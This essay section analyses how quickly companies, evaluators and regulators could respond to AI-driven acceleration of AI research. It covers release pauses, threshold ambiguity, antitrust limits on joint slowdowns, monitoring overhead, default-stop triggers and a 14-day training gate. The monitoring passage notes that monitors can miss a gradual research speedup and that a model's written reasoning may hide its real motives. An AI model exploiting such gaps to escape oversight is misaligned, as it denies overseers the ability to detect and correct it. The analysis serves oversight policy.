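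### When outsiders can start counting

Outsiders can't respond to a new model until they learn that it exists. Mowshowitz notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so people who saw only the public models had weaker evidence of acceleration.

This gap may widen. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. The pause protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't by itself stop Anthropic from using the models in research. If staff use a model for 60 days before outsiders hear of it, and outsiders respond 27 days later, the total delay is 87 days.

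Unclear triggers can delay decisions even when outsiders have access. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's threshold definitions, once simple statements, have become more detailed. The added detail should make the rules more precise, but it also gives people more conditions to argue about. On 9 November, the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that Anthropic did not think the model had met the threshold. The next day's filing said that the company had met it. Zinner explains that both statements can be true because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's expected progress. A regulator who had required a halt once "the threshold" was met would still have had to decide which statement counted.

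### Rivalry and the law

Companies also have reasons to decide slowly when stopping would help a competitor. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work and Anthropic did not. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary while its safeguards held, and pointed to its risk report. In the private version of that report, Anthropic called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that neither company was stopping altogether.

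Anthropic has since put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, according to StanislavKrym (2026), who quotes Amodei in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it by pausing for six weeks.

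The six-week delay is some evidence against the view that Anthropic would never slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (October 2026) concluded from the company's prospectus that it would accept outside evaluators on its own but would slow frontier development only if the whole industry did. He also took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement. A single delay of six weeks is compatible with that plan, but repeated delays would be much harder to reconcile with it.

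If companies slowed down together, none would fall behind the others, but they might break competition law. Chan and Huamani date Amodei's first public call for a slowdown to 12 September. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI six days later, on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

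The suit may fail, but it gives company lawyers a reason to examine any joint pause before managers agree to it. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law for safety talks. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid much of the problem, since the companies wouldn't need an agreement among themselves, but lawmakers would have to pass it well before it was needed.

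### Shortening the response

In most of these cases, people were handling a problem for the first time, so supporters of continuous monitoring can reasonably argue that past delays are a poor guide to how quickly a prepared company could respond.

Suppose OpenAI's present monitors had caught the Medicare breach within an hour. If the company had still taken 26 days to tell Australia, and the agency another 12 days to respond, the total would have been 38 days, which is over the limit. If OpenAI had also told the agency at once, the total would have been about 12 days, which is within the limit even at twice the current pace. Better monitoring would have saved the most time, but prompt reporting was also needed to meet the limit.

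Monitors work best on individual actions, such as breaking into a server. A model could make research twice as fast without doing anything suspicious, and then no alert would show the speedup. Monitors can also be wrong about a model's intentions. Fortune notes that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its actual motives.

Monitoring also uses chips, and The Next Web puts its computing overhead at 20%. If OpenAI took a fifth of its experiment compute for monitoring, research effort would fall by about 11% under the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights. Monitoring would then slow the research loop slightly while helping overseers work faster.

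Agreed triggers can speed up decisions, especially if stopping is the default. OpenAI's staff must pause a run unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic's rule let research continue while people studied whether the threshold had been crossed. If the company had instead been required to treat the threshold as crossed unless it could rule that out, the word "plausible" in the private risk report would have been enough. That would have cut the delay from 118 days to about 30, which is close to the limit at the current pace.

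This default would have restricted models that both Anthropic and METR considered low-risk. A company that stops whenever a model has plausibly crossed a threshold will often stop unnecessarily, and after several false alarms its managers will want to loosen the default. It is easier to keep if the first response is mild, such as extra evaluation and a short hold on new uses, with a full halt only if the evidence gets worse.

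Evaluators who already work inside the company can understand its work sooner. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's acceleration on 5 November, after studying internal data that the company provided over about eleven weeks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal risk report to work from for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. A permanent team wouldn't have to start from scratch each time and could begin studying a model during training. Comprehension audits could also save time by making sure that the company's own staff can explain what they have built. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has begun working with them voluntarily.

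### Making the loop wait

Overseers can also gain time by lengthening the research cycle. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to improve future models. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, presents this experiment as a small first step towards a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement.

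The gain for steering is small. If *R* is 2 and *T* rises from 120 days to 134, the shortest time in which a lead can double also rises by 14 days. The tolerable response time is 0.225 times that doubling time, so it grows from 27 days to about 30. The same 14-day increase adds about three days whatever the original cycle length.

The waiting period is more useful as a gate. Evaluators can test the new model for 14 days while it does no research on its successor, so a slow answer carries less risk. But they have to finish in that time or be able to extend it. Anthropic took 30 days to report on its July models, and METR's review took another 83. Waiting for both would take 113 days and nearly double a four-month cycle. A company in a close race would be unlikely to accept that voluntarily, so a short gate works only if evaluators are ready when training ends.

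The effect of the gate also depends on what it covers. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and the rule as described lets existing models keep improving code and tools. In the earlier example where these faster improvements alone had an *R* of 1.1, a 14-day wait for new models would lengthen the shortest doubling time only from 29 days to about 30.
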